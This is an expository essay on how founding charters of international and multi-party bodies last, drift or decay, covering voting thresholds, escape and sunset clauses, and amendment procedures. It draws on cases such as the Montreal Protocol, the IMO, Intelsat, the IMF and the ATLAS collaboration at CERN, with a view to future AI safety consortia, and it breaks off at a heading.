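# How founding charters of multi-party bodies last, drift and decay, and what this means for AI safety consortia

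## What a founding charter does, and how it can last, drift or decay

A founding charter is the document that sets up a body through which several governments, institutes or companies act together. It sets out the body's purpose, members and organs, how it makes decisions, and how members can change any of this. Examples include the Charter of the United Nations, the articles of a trade association, the memorandum behind the ATLAS particle detector at CERN, and whatever text will set up the standards body that AI developers are planning. These documents differ widely in legal force. Most outlast their authors' time in office, so people who had no part in negotiating them have to work with their wording.

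### Why parties write one

Governments and companies can often act alone or cooperate without a written agreement. Whether they need a charter depends on the problem they face. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, reviews the standard game-theory distinction between coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, such as which side ships should pass on, a party that breaks the agreed rule also hurts itself, so the rule needs little enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all complied, so the parties need a way to detect and punish cheating.

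A standing body also saves effort. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, describes a rational institutionalist view in which members get information about one another, avoid negotiating afresh each time, and have somewhere to settle what their rules mean. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, argue that formal organisations are useful to states because they are centralised, with one body doing the joint work, and independent, with no single member running that body.

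Many bodies are not based on a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, attribute this to states' need for flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, finds this explanation too generous and argues that informality lets officials in powerful states keep their autonomy and helps politicians get around opponents at home. Both explanations can be true of the same body, since weak enforcement may suit the members as a group and also the officials who would otherwise have to answer to a parliament.

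### Why every charter is incomplete

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every possible future situation. No charter comes close to this, and Koremenos gives three reasons. Drafters cannot think of every case. Deciding what to do in each case they can think of takes time and bargaining. Describing a case precisely enough for an outside judge to verify that it has happened can take more effort than it is worth.

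Her data suggest that negotiators often face this uncertainty. She drew a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and had coders judge which problems each one addressed. Of 145 agreements, 66 percent dealt with uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning events beyond the parties' control that change what the deal is worth to them. Disputes over who gets what came up in 28 percent and enforcement problems in 27 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on coders' judgements, but uncertainty about the state of the world came up more than twice as often as either of the other problems.

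A court or arbitrator can fill the gaps in a charter later, and Koremenos found that vaguer agreements tend to send more disputes to outside judges. A time limit works as insurance because the parties commit for some years and then review the agreement. She found that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less when fixed terms are burdensome. Drafters may also leave a gap on purpose. Cooley and Spruyt's *Contracting States* studies deals over sovereign territory and functions that governments kept ambiguous so they could renegotiate them later. Some of these deals became lasting arrangements and others collapsed.

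Gaps in a charter are risky because members may read them differently. In *Discovering Cooperation*, Marks, Lenz and colleagues (2014) propose that parties will accept a very incomplete contract only where they already share an understanding of what it is for. They report that the incompleteness of the founding contract shaped later reform in their data on 35 regional organisations from 1950 to 2010. If they are right, a three-page charter may work well for old partners but only postpone a quarrel among rivals.

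### The legal forms

*Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines for the Organization of American States' legal committee, sorts agreements by the law that governs them. International law governs treaties, and national law or non-state rules govern contracts. No law governs political commitments, which rest only on politics and morality.

A treaty gives states rights against one another, but these rights are more limited than they sound. Only about half of the agreements in Koremenos's sample contain any provision for settling disputes, and only 3 percent explicitly call for domestic laws to implement the agreement. She thinks the agreements without dispute provisions lack them because states avoid tribunals they don't need, and provide for one only where uncertainty is high or cheating is tempting. Companies and individuals can usually enforce a treaty only if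 it gives them that right, as many investment treaties do.

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written agreement on who will do what, usually with a statement that it is not legally binding. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure describes such documents between states as political commitments. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that clarifies international law, is now drafting a definition. The draft, presented in June in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), covers written agreements between states, international organisations or both that do not in themselves create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. National law may still give them binding effects. The draft leaves out private bodies, so it does not protect a memorandum between companies, and a national court could consider whether the companies had made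 a contract.

A charter's title does little to settle whether it is legally binding. Hollis lists wording that points towards a treaty ("shall", "must", "undertake") and wording that points towards a political commitment ("should", "seek", "intend"), but warns that no word is decisive. Some governments go by what the drafters intended and others by the text and its context, so two states can sign the same document and disagree about whether it binds them. He recommends including a sentence that says whether the document is binding. If it is not, members cannot sue over a breach, but they can still enforce the deal by complaining, withholding their own contribution or leaving.

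Companies more often use a corporate charter with bylaws. The founders register a company or non-profit association under national law. The charter fixes its purpose and basic structure, and the bylaws set the working rules on meetings, committees and votes. Directors, and members where the law gives them standing, can go to court if the board breaks these rules. In the United States, a state attorney general can also act against a charity that abandons its purpose. Courts mostly enforce procedure and the duties of directors, and will rarely rule that a board chose a poor safety standard.

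In the last form, the participants sign a contract with an existing foundation instead of creating a new legal person. The foundation holds the money and trademarks and employs any staff, while a project charter under the contract sets out who decides on the work. The Linux Foundation, a US non-profit, hosts many software projects this way. Either side can enforce the contract against the other under the national law it names. The arrangement is quick to set up, but it leaves the project dependent on the host's board and rules.

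### The parts of a charter

*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) describes international bodies by their membership, scope, centralisation, control and flexibility. Most charter clauses deal with one of these.

The purpose clause sets the body's scope, which may be one product, as with the oil exporters' group OPEC, or nearly everything, as with the United Nations. Membership clauses set out who may join, who admits them and whether the others can expel them. Koremenos and colleagues had expected founders to restrict membership where cheating was a serious risk, but all three case studies that examined this contradicted them. States rarely expel anyone, because the agreement may not work without the offender. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, and a clean-water agreement without Germany would be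 useless.

The organs are usually an assembly of all members, a smaller council or board, and a secretariat of permanent staff who run the body between meetings. A headquarters is weak evidence of how much authority the members have handed over. Koremenos and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization as highly formal but weakly centralised in the tasks it carries out.

Votes are where founders bargain hardest over control. Most institutions give each member one vote, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Union and the UN Security Council give large members more votes or an effective veto. A decision rule is the share or kind of agreement a body needs before it can act. The main ones are:

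- Unanimity: every member must agree. All EU member states must ratify a change to the EU's founding treaties.
- Consensus: a decision passes if no member formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) normally decides this way.
- Simple majority: more than half of the votes cast. The UN General Assembly settles ordinary questions so.
- Qualified majority: a share set higher than a bare majority, for example two thirds or 85 percent. The General Assembly needs two thirds for a recommendation on peace and security.
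- Weighted voting: members hold unequal numbers of votes. In the IMF a member's votes rise with its financial quota.
- Veto: a single member can block. Any of the five permanent members can stop a substantive Security Council resolution.

These rules combine in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if votes are weighted and a decision needs 85 percent of them, any member with more than 15 percent can block it, even if the charter never mentions a veto.

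A charter's funding clauses set who pays, how much, and whether payment is required or voluntary. Members can also promise deliverables (components or services) instead of money.

The remaining clauses deal with change. A flexibility clause is any provision for amendment, withdrawal, escape, review or expiry. One kind, the sunset clause, ends the agreement on a set date unless the members renew it. Charters vary widely in how much flexibility they allow. Koremenos and colleagues contrast the rigid promises of the Outer Space Treaty with the WTO's rules, which let states alter their obligations in unusual circumstances. The amendment rule deserves particular care, because if changing a charter requires everyone's consent, any member can block a repair. Dissolution clauses set out who can end the body and who gets its assets. An organisation can end by death, where nothing takes over its work,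 by replacement, where a new body does, or by integration into an existing one.

### What exactly has survived

When people say an institution has lasted, they may mean the text of its charter, the organisation itself (staff, meetings, budget), its work, or its original purpose. Any of these can be lost while the others remain.

States can abolish an organisation and keep the rules it administered, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 acquired a secretariat and regular meetings. In 1995 the WTO replaced it, with a stronger system for settling disputes, as Thompson and Snidal recount in *International organization*. The WTO's founding treaty incorporated the GATT's rules, which still apply.

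An organisation can also survive while doing little of its intended work. The UN Security Council kept its seats, staff and meetings through the Cold War, but the two blocs often failed to agree on how to handle threats to security. After the Cold War, the Council became far more active and peacekeeping operations multiplied, even though the veto had not changed. So the deadlock was reversible and was caused mainly by relations between the members.

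Other bodies stay active but take on new work. Thompson and Snidal describe how the World Bank began with the rebuilding of Europe and soon moved to lending for economic development, and how the IMF moved from temporary balance-of-payments loans and stable exchange rates to long-term debt and financial crises. It is debatable whether these changes were unfaithful to the founding charters. The Bank's formal name, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, included both tasks from the start.

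A purpose can also outlive both the charter and the organisation. The League of Nations stayed true to its purpose of preventing war but failed to achieve it, and its members dissolved it in 1946. The United Nations took over the League's aim of collective security under a new charter.

### Drift, capture and decay

Political scientists developed much of the vocabulary of drift to describe US government agencies. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, separates two risks that any legislature faces when it creates an agency. Bureaucratic drift occurs when a body's staff, who know more than its founders and may want different things, move its conduct away from the founders' aims. Coalitional drift, which Gersen calls legislative drift, occurs when later members or governments move the body away from those aims because they want something else.

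The remedies conflict. Founders who fear their staff will want close oversight, detailed procedures and control over appointments, while founders who fear their successors will want to put the body out of the successors' reach. Gersen cites evidence that US states use insulated boards more as political uncertainty grows. But insulating staff from later members also prevents those members from correcting staff who stray. The problem is probably worse in an international body or a consortium than in a legislature, because where members decide by consensus, one member who is happy with what the staff are doing can block a correction.

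Bureaucratic drift can involve disclaiming power as well as seeking it. The US Environmental Protection Agency once insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco. Gersen suggests that such agencies may value autonomy more than broader authority.

Capture is control of a body's decisions by a member, funder or industry at the expense of its stated purpose. It differs from coalitional drift, in which the members who hold the votes have changed their minds. Founders can build capture into a body from the start. Gersen, for example, reports the argument that a single agency for a single industry may be especially attentive to that industry's views.

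A body decays when it loses the ability or will to do its work but continues to exist. This can happen without anyone intending it. By the mid-2010s, the US agency that enforces the Fair Labor Standards Act had as many investigators as in 1948 and six times the caseload. An abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* describes a mathematical model of this problem, in which the effects of fixed rules change as circumstances change. In the model, high voting thresholds combined with an autonomous agency reduce the damage, because legislators then delegate the adjustments to the agency. This result is theoretical, and it supports giving agencies the kind of autonomy that worries people who fear bureaucratic drift.

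### Four rival accounts

On the adaptable-rules account, a body lasts when its charter lets members revise, suspend or leave their commitments as circumstances change. On the shared-work account, it lasts because members depend on one another's contributions and have learned to trust each other. On the staff account, a permanent secretariat helps the body survive but also steers it towards the staff's own aims. On the power account, a body does what its strongest members and funders want, and changes when they want something different.

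The accounts disagree, first, on whether adaptable rules help a body last longer. Koremenos and colleagues found support in five of eight case studies for the idea that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. This is good evidence about what founders choose, but not that flexible bodies last longer. On the power account, strong members would get their exceptions whether or not a clause allowed them.

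People also disagree about whether a charter needs to be legally binding. If the shared-work account is right, members who need each other will keep promises that no court can enforce. A sceptic would answer that this holds only until one member no longer needs the others.

The deepest disagreement is over whether survival is a sign of success. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 as having ended, and gives several reasons why a body might survive without deserving to. States may keep a mediocre body because negotiating a new one would take more effort. Its staff may find a new task once the original one is done. Powerful states may not yet have reconsidered it. An ending does not always mean failure either, because the count includes weak bodies that members replaced with stronger ones.

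## The case for charters that are built to be changed

A government that signs a rigid long-term agreement may take on burdens that nobody foresaw, but if it refuses to sign, it loses the benefits of cooperation. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue that this choice is easier when members can adjust the terms later. They assume that governments are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a guaranteed result to a gamble with the same average result.

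The option to adjust an agreement can matter even to a country that is not risk-averse. Suppose an agreement has an 80 percent chance of bringing a country a gain of 10 and a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 50. On average the country loses 2, so it stays out. If it can limit the loss to 5 by suspending its obligations in the bad case, it gains 7 on average and joins. If the bad case then happens, the government can pause its obligations and resume them later, instead of having to accept the full loss, break the agreement or leave.

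Koremenos later took this further in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (2016), part of her book on treaty design. She calls uncertainty a major source of broken promises between states, and deduces from theory that states are less likely to break agreements designed to accommodate uncertainty.

Koremenos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a member deal with a special problem, such as a surge in steel imports, while the rules stay the same for everyone else. Transformative flexibility lets the members renegotiate the agreement itself. Koremenos and colleagues expect founders to choose more flexible terms when they face uncertainty or disagree over how to divide the gains. A long agreement makes such disagreements worse, because each side bargains harder over terms that will bind it for decades. They expect less flexibility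 in large groups, where renegotiation is difficult. For example, commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G-7.

Most treaties allow some adjustment. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 percent of the agreements in her random sample have withdrawal provisions and 19 percent have escape clauses. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, have no withdrawal provision, escape clause or time limit. The sample contains only agreements that came into force, so it can't show how many negotiations failed because the proposed terms were too rigid.

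### How the devices work

An escape clause lets a member suspend some of its obligations for a time without leaving. The best-known example was in the GATT, the forerunner of the WTO. If unforeseen developments led to imports that seriously injured domestic producers, a government could temporarily raise trade barriers it had promised to keep low. The government was supposed to compensate the exporting countries, and if it did not, they could withdraw concessions of similar value. These consequences were meant to discourage governments from using the clause whenever a promise became inconvenient.

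In practice, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*, governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, while compensation and retaliation dwindled until they hardly mattered. Members came to rely instead on requiring a government to prove that it met certain conditions. Others could challenge its case before the WTO, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. An escape clause can therefore deter abuse either through compensation and retaliation or through outside review, but drafters who choose compensation and retaliation should not assume that members will keep using them.

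Human rights treaties have similar clauses for national emergencies. Helfer describes research showing that stable democracies with strong courts are among the most likely to use them. Autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, including violations of rights that the treaties never allow governments to suspend. A clause that requires members to give reasons therefore seems mainly to restrain governments that already answer to courts and voters.

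**Withdrawal with notice.** A member that wants to leave usually sends a short letter to the depositary, the government or office that keeps the treaty's official records. The member remains bound for a notice period, most often six or twelve months. Some treaties also bar withdrawal in their first years. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets members leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

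Helfer cites a study by Koremenos and Nau that found longer notice periods in agreements whose members had more reason to cheat. Long notice gives the other members time to prepare and makes it harder for a member to leave just when cheating would benefit it most. Helfer also counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004. Withdrawal is therefore a regular part of treaty practice, though these withdrawals were from only 191 of the agreements.

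Members can also use the threat of leaving to get better terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives something up when it agrees to clauses that make leaving harder. Founders may therefore find that the members they most need to keep are the least willing to accept a long notice period.

**Sunset and review dates.** A review clause requires members to discuss the terms on a set date, but the agreement continues if they fail to agree. Under a sunset clause, it would end. In Koremenos's sample, more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a finite duration.

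*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2003), also by Koremenos, models mathematically why this can help. At the start, the parties do not know how the agreement will divide the gains. They run it for a trial period, see who benefits, and then renegotiate. Renegotiation is worth more when the parties are very unsure about the division, and less when other events obscure the agreement's effects or when the talks are expensive.

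She applies this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union bargained long and hard with states without nuclear weapons over how long the treaty should last. It came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That fits the model, though the extension also ended the leverage that an expiry date had given the states without nuclear weapons.

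An expiry date can do damage when negotiators are late with a replacement. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired in 2009 before its successor was in force, and the United States and Russia went without on-site inspections of each other's nuclear forces for more than a year. A review date in place of the expiry date would have kept the inspections going during the talks.

The trial period can also end badly if members are free to leave at any time. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model an agreement that favours one party, although neither knows which at the outset. They learn which as disputes arise, and a party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that it is the loser. In the model, such agreements can end too early or last too long, and vague terms prolong them by slowing the learning. Koremenos's parties, by contrast, use what they learn to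 adjust the terms. A charter that reveals winners and losers therefore needs a way to redistribute the gains before the losers leave.

*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate significantly affects how long they choose to commit. If so, some time limits reflect surrounding agreements as well as uncertainty about the future.

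**Amendment thresholds.** Drafters must decide how many members have to vote for a change, how many must then ratify it, and whether it binds members that refuse it. A low voting threshold achieves little if two thirds of the members' parliaments must then approve the text. The rules can also change over time. Koremenos and colleagues cite the Antarctic Treaty, which members could change only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years. After that, any member could press for a renegotiation under majority rule. This arrangement gave each state a veto while nobody knew how the treaty would work, and relaxed the rule once members had experience with it.

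Figures, lists and test methods that will soon be out of date can go in a technical annex, which drafters can make easier to amend than the rest of the treaty. Members agree to the amendment procedure once, when they ratify the treaty, so they need not ratify each later change. Under tacit acceptance, a change to the annex takes effect on a set date unless enough members object, so a government that does nothing counts as having agreed.

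### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its drafters expected the science to change, and they allowed members to alter the controls on listed chemicals by a procedure called adjustment:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends proposed changes to all members at least six months before their meeting.
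3. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, as set out in the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI.
4. The depositary notifies all members of the decision.
5. Six months later the new controls bind every member, including any that voted against them, unless the decision sets another date.

The vote is a last resort, but it affects the search for consensus because a government that holds out knows the others can outvote it.

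At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers could together block an adjustment. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced that condition. An adjustment now also needs a majority among the developing countries that the protocol treats separately and another among the remaining members. Either group can block an adjustment the other wants, but no single country has a veto.

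A change can be as small as one number. University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records a 1995 decision in Vienna that replaced "three point one" with "two point eight". The figure was a percentage in the formula that capped consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of substitutes for the worst ozone-depleting chemicals. The members adopted their decisions on 7 December 1995, and most of them became binding about eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that an earlier set, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, also became binding after about eight months, on 7 March 1991.

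Members of the Montreal Protocol can use adjustment only to change the controls on chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a new group of chemicals, they must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They used this slower route in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. So governments accepted that they could be outvoted on how fast to act, but kept the right to refuse any expansion of the treaty's coverage.

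### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, turned to tacit acceptance because its earlier procedure had failed. IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to its treaties, explains that an amendment usually took effect only after two thirds of a treaty's members had formally accepted it, which became harder as membership grew. For example, a convention that needed 20 ratifications to take effect and now has 90 members would need 60 acceptances to change. Between 1966 and 1973, governments voted to adopt six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), but too few formally accepted them for any to come into force.

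In 1974 governments replaced the whole SOLAS convention and included a new amendment procedure. IMO's safety committee, joined by any SOLAS members outside it, adopts a change to the technical annex by a two-thirds vote. The change is then accepted after a set period, normally two years and never less than one, unless objections come from more than a third of the members or from members that together own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. With 150 members, the old rule required 100 governments to accept a change before it could take effect, while under the new rule a change needs no further approvals and 51 objections are enough to block it. IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

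The tonnage rule protects the large shipping states, since a handful of countries with very large ship registers could reach the threshold together. The SOLAS text published by the legal database i-law also protects individual governments by exempting a member from an annex change for as long as it maintains its objection. Changes to the articles and to the annex's first chapter, which contains general provisions, bind only governments that have accepted them. A SOLAS member can therefore opt out of a technical change that a dissenting Montreal Protocol member would have to follow.

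Tacit acceptance begins only after a vote to adopt the change, so it can't help when that vote fails. IMO members have been negotiating a Net-Zero Framework that would combine stricter fuel standards for large ships with a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. It would be a new chapter in an annex to IMO's main pollution treaty, and two thirds of that annex's members present and voting must support it for it to be adopted. In October 2025 a simple majority voted to adjourn the meeting that was due to decide on adoption.

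At the next committee session, in spring 2026, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. If those countries voted the same way, support would be about 54 percent, well short of two thirds. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that more talks in November left the main differences unresolved.

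The dispute is also about procedure. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a US transport official warned that IMO's future was at risk if it adopted decisions without "explicit acceptance". In treaty practice, that phrase normally means that a change binds only governments that formally agree to it. Governments that accepted silence as consent for lifeboat standards may well object to doing so for a price on fuel emissions.

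### Intelsat's planned renegotiation

In 1964 a group of mostly Western governments agreed to build a worldwide commercial satellite network, later called Intelsat. The United States had the satellites and the rockets. European governments did not want to make the American lead permanent, but waiting for their own industries to catch up would have delayed the network for years. So the members signed an interim agreement, which required the governing committee to report by January 1969 on permanent arrangements. The report would then go to a conference of all members.

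Members had votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had created for the purpose, held 61 percent, the European members together held 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 percent. On major decisions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant 73.5 percent while Comsat held 61. Comsat could block any decision, but it needed some European support to pass a major one, because even with Canada, Australia and Japan it had only 69.5 percent. The agreement also allowed new members to buy in, which would reduce everyone's share, though Comsat's could not fall below 50.6 percent.

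The conference opened in February 1969 and took more than two years. The permanent agreements came into force in February 1973, three years after the target date. The delay did not interrupt the service, because the interim agreement remained in force until the permanent ones replaced it. This continuity is the main difference from the arms treaty that expired in 2009.

The new terms tied each member's investment share to its use of the system and limited any one governor on the board to 40 percent of the votes. Important board decisions needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share. One governor with 40 percent could block the first route, but blocking the second took at least four governors. The United States had lost its veto through a renegotiation that it had accepted in advance.

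By the 1990s undersea fibre cables and private satellite companies were competing with Intelsat, which as a treaty organisation was slow to respond. Its members agreed to privatise it, and in July 2001 they transferred the satellites to a commercial company. A small intergovernmental body remained to ensure that the company kept serving poorly connected countries. Privatisation preserved the work and part of the public purpose, but little of the original organisation.

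Intelsat's change of 1973 supports the case for adaptable rules. Its privatisation is weaker evidence, because the US Congress had passed a law in 2000 threatening to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. That pressure might have worked even under a charter that was harder to change.

### Who can block a change

Members can use an amendment clause only if nobody with enough votes to block the change opposes it. If a decision needs a share *q* of all votes, any member with more than 1 − *q* of the votes can block it alone, because the other members together hold less than *q*. The same is true of a group of members that votes together.

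Take a body of eight members with one vote each and a 75 percent rule. Six must agree, because six eighths is exactly 75 percent, so any three can block. Two members hold exactly 25 percent, which is not enough. If the drafters had written "more than 75 percent", seven would have to agree and two could block. Small bodies produce other surprises:

| Share of the eight votes required | Members who must agree | Members who can block |
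|---|---|---|
| More than half | 5 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 3 |
| 75 percent | 6 | 3 |
| 85 percent | 7 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 8 | 1 |

With eight equal members, thresholds of two thirds and 75 percent both require six votes, and 90 percent requires all eight. If the charter counts only votes cast and two members abstain, five votes are enough to meet the 75 percent threshold.

Votes at the IMF are unequal, and the United States can block a charter amendment alone. An amendment needs the approval of three fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of the total votes, and changes to members' financial quotas also need 85 percent. The United States has about 16.5 percent, so if it votes no, the others can reach only about 83.5 percent. No other country holds more than 15 percent, though several could block a change together. Most everyday decisions, including loans, need only a majority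 of the votes cast, so the United States can be outvoted on them.

Until 1978 an amendment needed 80 percent of the votes, so a single member had to hold more than 20 percent to block one. As the US share fell towards that level, the members raised the requirement to 85 percent, which preserved the US veto. Lowering the requirement would also need 85 percent, so the United States can block any attempt to remove its veto.

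A member can use such a veto without voting no. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that gave larger shares to emerging economies, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress approved it. For five years, American inaction held up a change that nearly all the other members had accepted.

Koremenos and colleagues see vetoes as themselves a form of insurance, because they protect members from decisions whose effects nobody can foresee. They also expect members that contribute more to demand more control. Both ideas reasonably explain why founders write vetoes into charters. But they expose a conflict within the case for adaptable rules, since uncertainty gives members a reason to want both terms they can change and a veto over the changes.

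### Opportunism and later majorities

Critics of easy change worry first about opportunism. Helfer points out that members may suspend their obligations or leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Even before anyone does, a government that expects its partners to quit has less reason to spend money on compliance. Regular renegotiation also gives each member a chance to hold up the agreement until it gets a larger share of the benefits. These problems grow with the number of members.

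Some bargains need rigid terms, as Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge when discussing Mitchell and Keilbach's work on environmental treaties. If a downstream country pays an upstream one to stop polluting a river, each gets what it wants only if the other does exactly what it promised, so flexibility for either side would undermine the deal.

Koremenos answers that most flexibility clauses contain their own restraints. Members may have to prove hardship, get approval, or wait out a notice period. In her view, these conditions keep members from using the clauses to wreck the agreement. The GATT's escape clause is a reason for some caution, because its written restraint weakened over time while members kept using the clause.

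The second worry is that a later majority will rewrite what the body is for. A government might join a safety body and find ten years later that newer members have turned it into a trade promotion body. One answer is to entrench the purpose, making it harder to change than everything else, while leaving procedures and technical rules open to change. The IMF's charter entrenches some protections this way. Every member must accept any change to the right to withdraw or to the rule that no member's quota may change without its consent.

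Entrenchment works only if the amendment clause has at least as much protection as the provisions it guards. Suppose seven of eight members must agree to change the purpose, but five can change the voting rules. Five members could reduce the requirement from seven to five and then rewrite the purpose themselves.

Even when a purpose clause is well protected, a majority that controls the budget can leave it untouched and stop paying for the work. The majority can also make large changes through a technical annex, because the line between a core aim and a technical detail is often a matter of political judgement. The Montreal Protocol draws that line fairly clearly by separating controls on listed chemicals from the addition of new ones. If a charter used a broad phrase such as "technical matters" instead, members would be likely to argue about its meaning whenever a change became expensive.

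Entrenching too much is also risky. If founders misjudge the problem, a small minority can stop later members from correcting the mistake. Rules that members cannot easily change also give the permanent staff more freedom to interpret them. Founders can reduce these risks by entrenching only a short statement of purpose, the right to leave and the amendment clause, and by setting a date on which members must review all three.

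## The case for non-binding memoranda and shared work

Flexible clauses help a body only if its members still want to work together. Physicists who have run large experiments tend to favour the shared-work account and think the division of work matters more than the charter's wording.

Their best example is ATLAS, a collaboration that built a particle detector weighing about 7,000 tonnes at CERN, the European physics laboratory, under a memorandum that is not legally binding. ATLAS has about 6,000 members from 248 institutes in 41 countries, according to Hoecker (2026), in *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN*, a talk to builders of open-source language models. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS, another experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson.

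### Fourteen years from workshop to signature

In 1984 physicists met in Lausanne to discuss whether a new collider could fit in a tunnel that CERN was planning for another machine. There was no project money, so small groups used their existing grants to work on detector ideas. CERN then set up research projects to test whether the technology was feasible (Nordberg, 2022, *How do Large Collaborations Work?*). Four groups proposed general-purpose detectors (Wells, 2024, *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments*). Two of them, EAGLE and ASCOT, merged in 1992 to form ATLAS. The collaboration officially began with their letter of intent, dated 1 October that year.

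The ATLAS construction memorandum almost certainly dates from 1998. Nordberg gives that year. A later funding agreement with Britain, ATLAS's *Recognition and Use of the UK TDAQ Deferral Funding* (2004), cites the memorandum under a 1998 document number, and its annexes use cost estimates dated 31 January 1998. The Max Planck Institute for Physics' *30 years of ATLAS* reports that 88 institutions from 24 countries signed a memorandum in 1992, but they probably signed the letter of intent.

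The memorandum came late. By 1998 the partners had merged rival designs, elected managers, built prototypes and won CERN's approval for construction. They knew what each institute could build before they put the division of work in writing. So they already had the shared understanding that, according to Marks and colleagues, a very incomplete contract needs.

### Paying in parts

Most of the funding agencies behind ATLAS promised deliverables. Nordberg compares the system to a potluck party, where each guest brings a dish. It works roughly like this:

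1. The collaboration lists the components it needs, each with a price in 1995 Swiss francs.
2. Institutes, backed by their national funding agencies, commit to building particular components.
3. Each agency gets credit for the listed price of what it delivers.
4. The collaboration pools the items that nobody has taken and collects money for them, which Nordberg likens to a tax.

The memorandum's annexes, with a funding table that ATLAS (2007) updated, divide even small components among several countries:

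| Component | Listed price (million francs) | Who promised it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon sensors for the central barrel | 8.55 | Japan 57%, UK 25%, Norway 18% |
| Electronics that select collisions from energy readings | 7.64 | UK 48.7%, Germany 38.1%, Sweden 7.8%, nobody 5.4% |
| Thin gap chambers, which detect muons | 3.39 | Israel 63%, Japan 37% |
| Disk storage for one day's raw data | 0.60 | CERN 25%, nobody 75% |

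The annexes record the gaps openly, so everyone who signed could see which items still had no provider.

Suppose a component listed at 8 million francs ends up costing 10 million. The agency that promised it normally pays the extra 2 million but still gets credit for only 8 million. If the agencies had paid cash into a central budget, all of them would have shared the overrun. Contributing deliverables instead of cash therefore gives each agency a reason to control its own costs. It also lets governments spend most of the money in their own laboratories and companies, which makes the spending easier to defend at home. Rudiger Voss, a former head of international relations at CERN, says in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 4* (2026) that American contributions are almost never cash.

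Some parts of a detector are too large or too widely shared for this. ATLAS ran its main magnets, cooling equipment and radiation shielding as common projects, which accounted for about 44 percent of the total. Agencies paid for some of these through a common fund and supplied others in kind. Japan's KEK laboratory, for example, took on building the central solenoid magnet.

The members agreed on a construction cost of 475 million francs, with no central reserve for overruns. They later needed about 72 million more, or 15 percent, and in October 2002 the funding agencies approved a plan to complete the detector. Hoecker acknowledges that the deliverables model doesn't always absorb overruns. The 475 million covers only materials and work by industry. He estimates that a full American-style costing, including all salaries, would have been two to three times higher. The 15 percent overrun is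 modest for a machine nobody had built before, but it excludes any overspending on staff.

### Who decides

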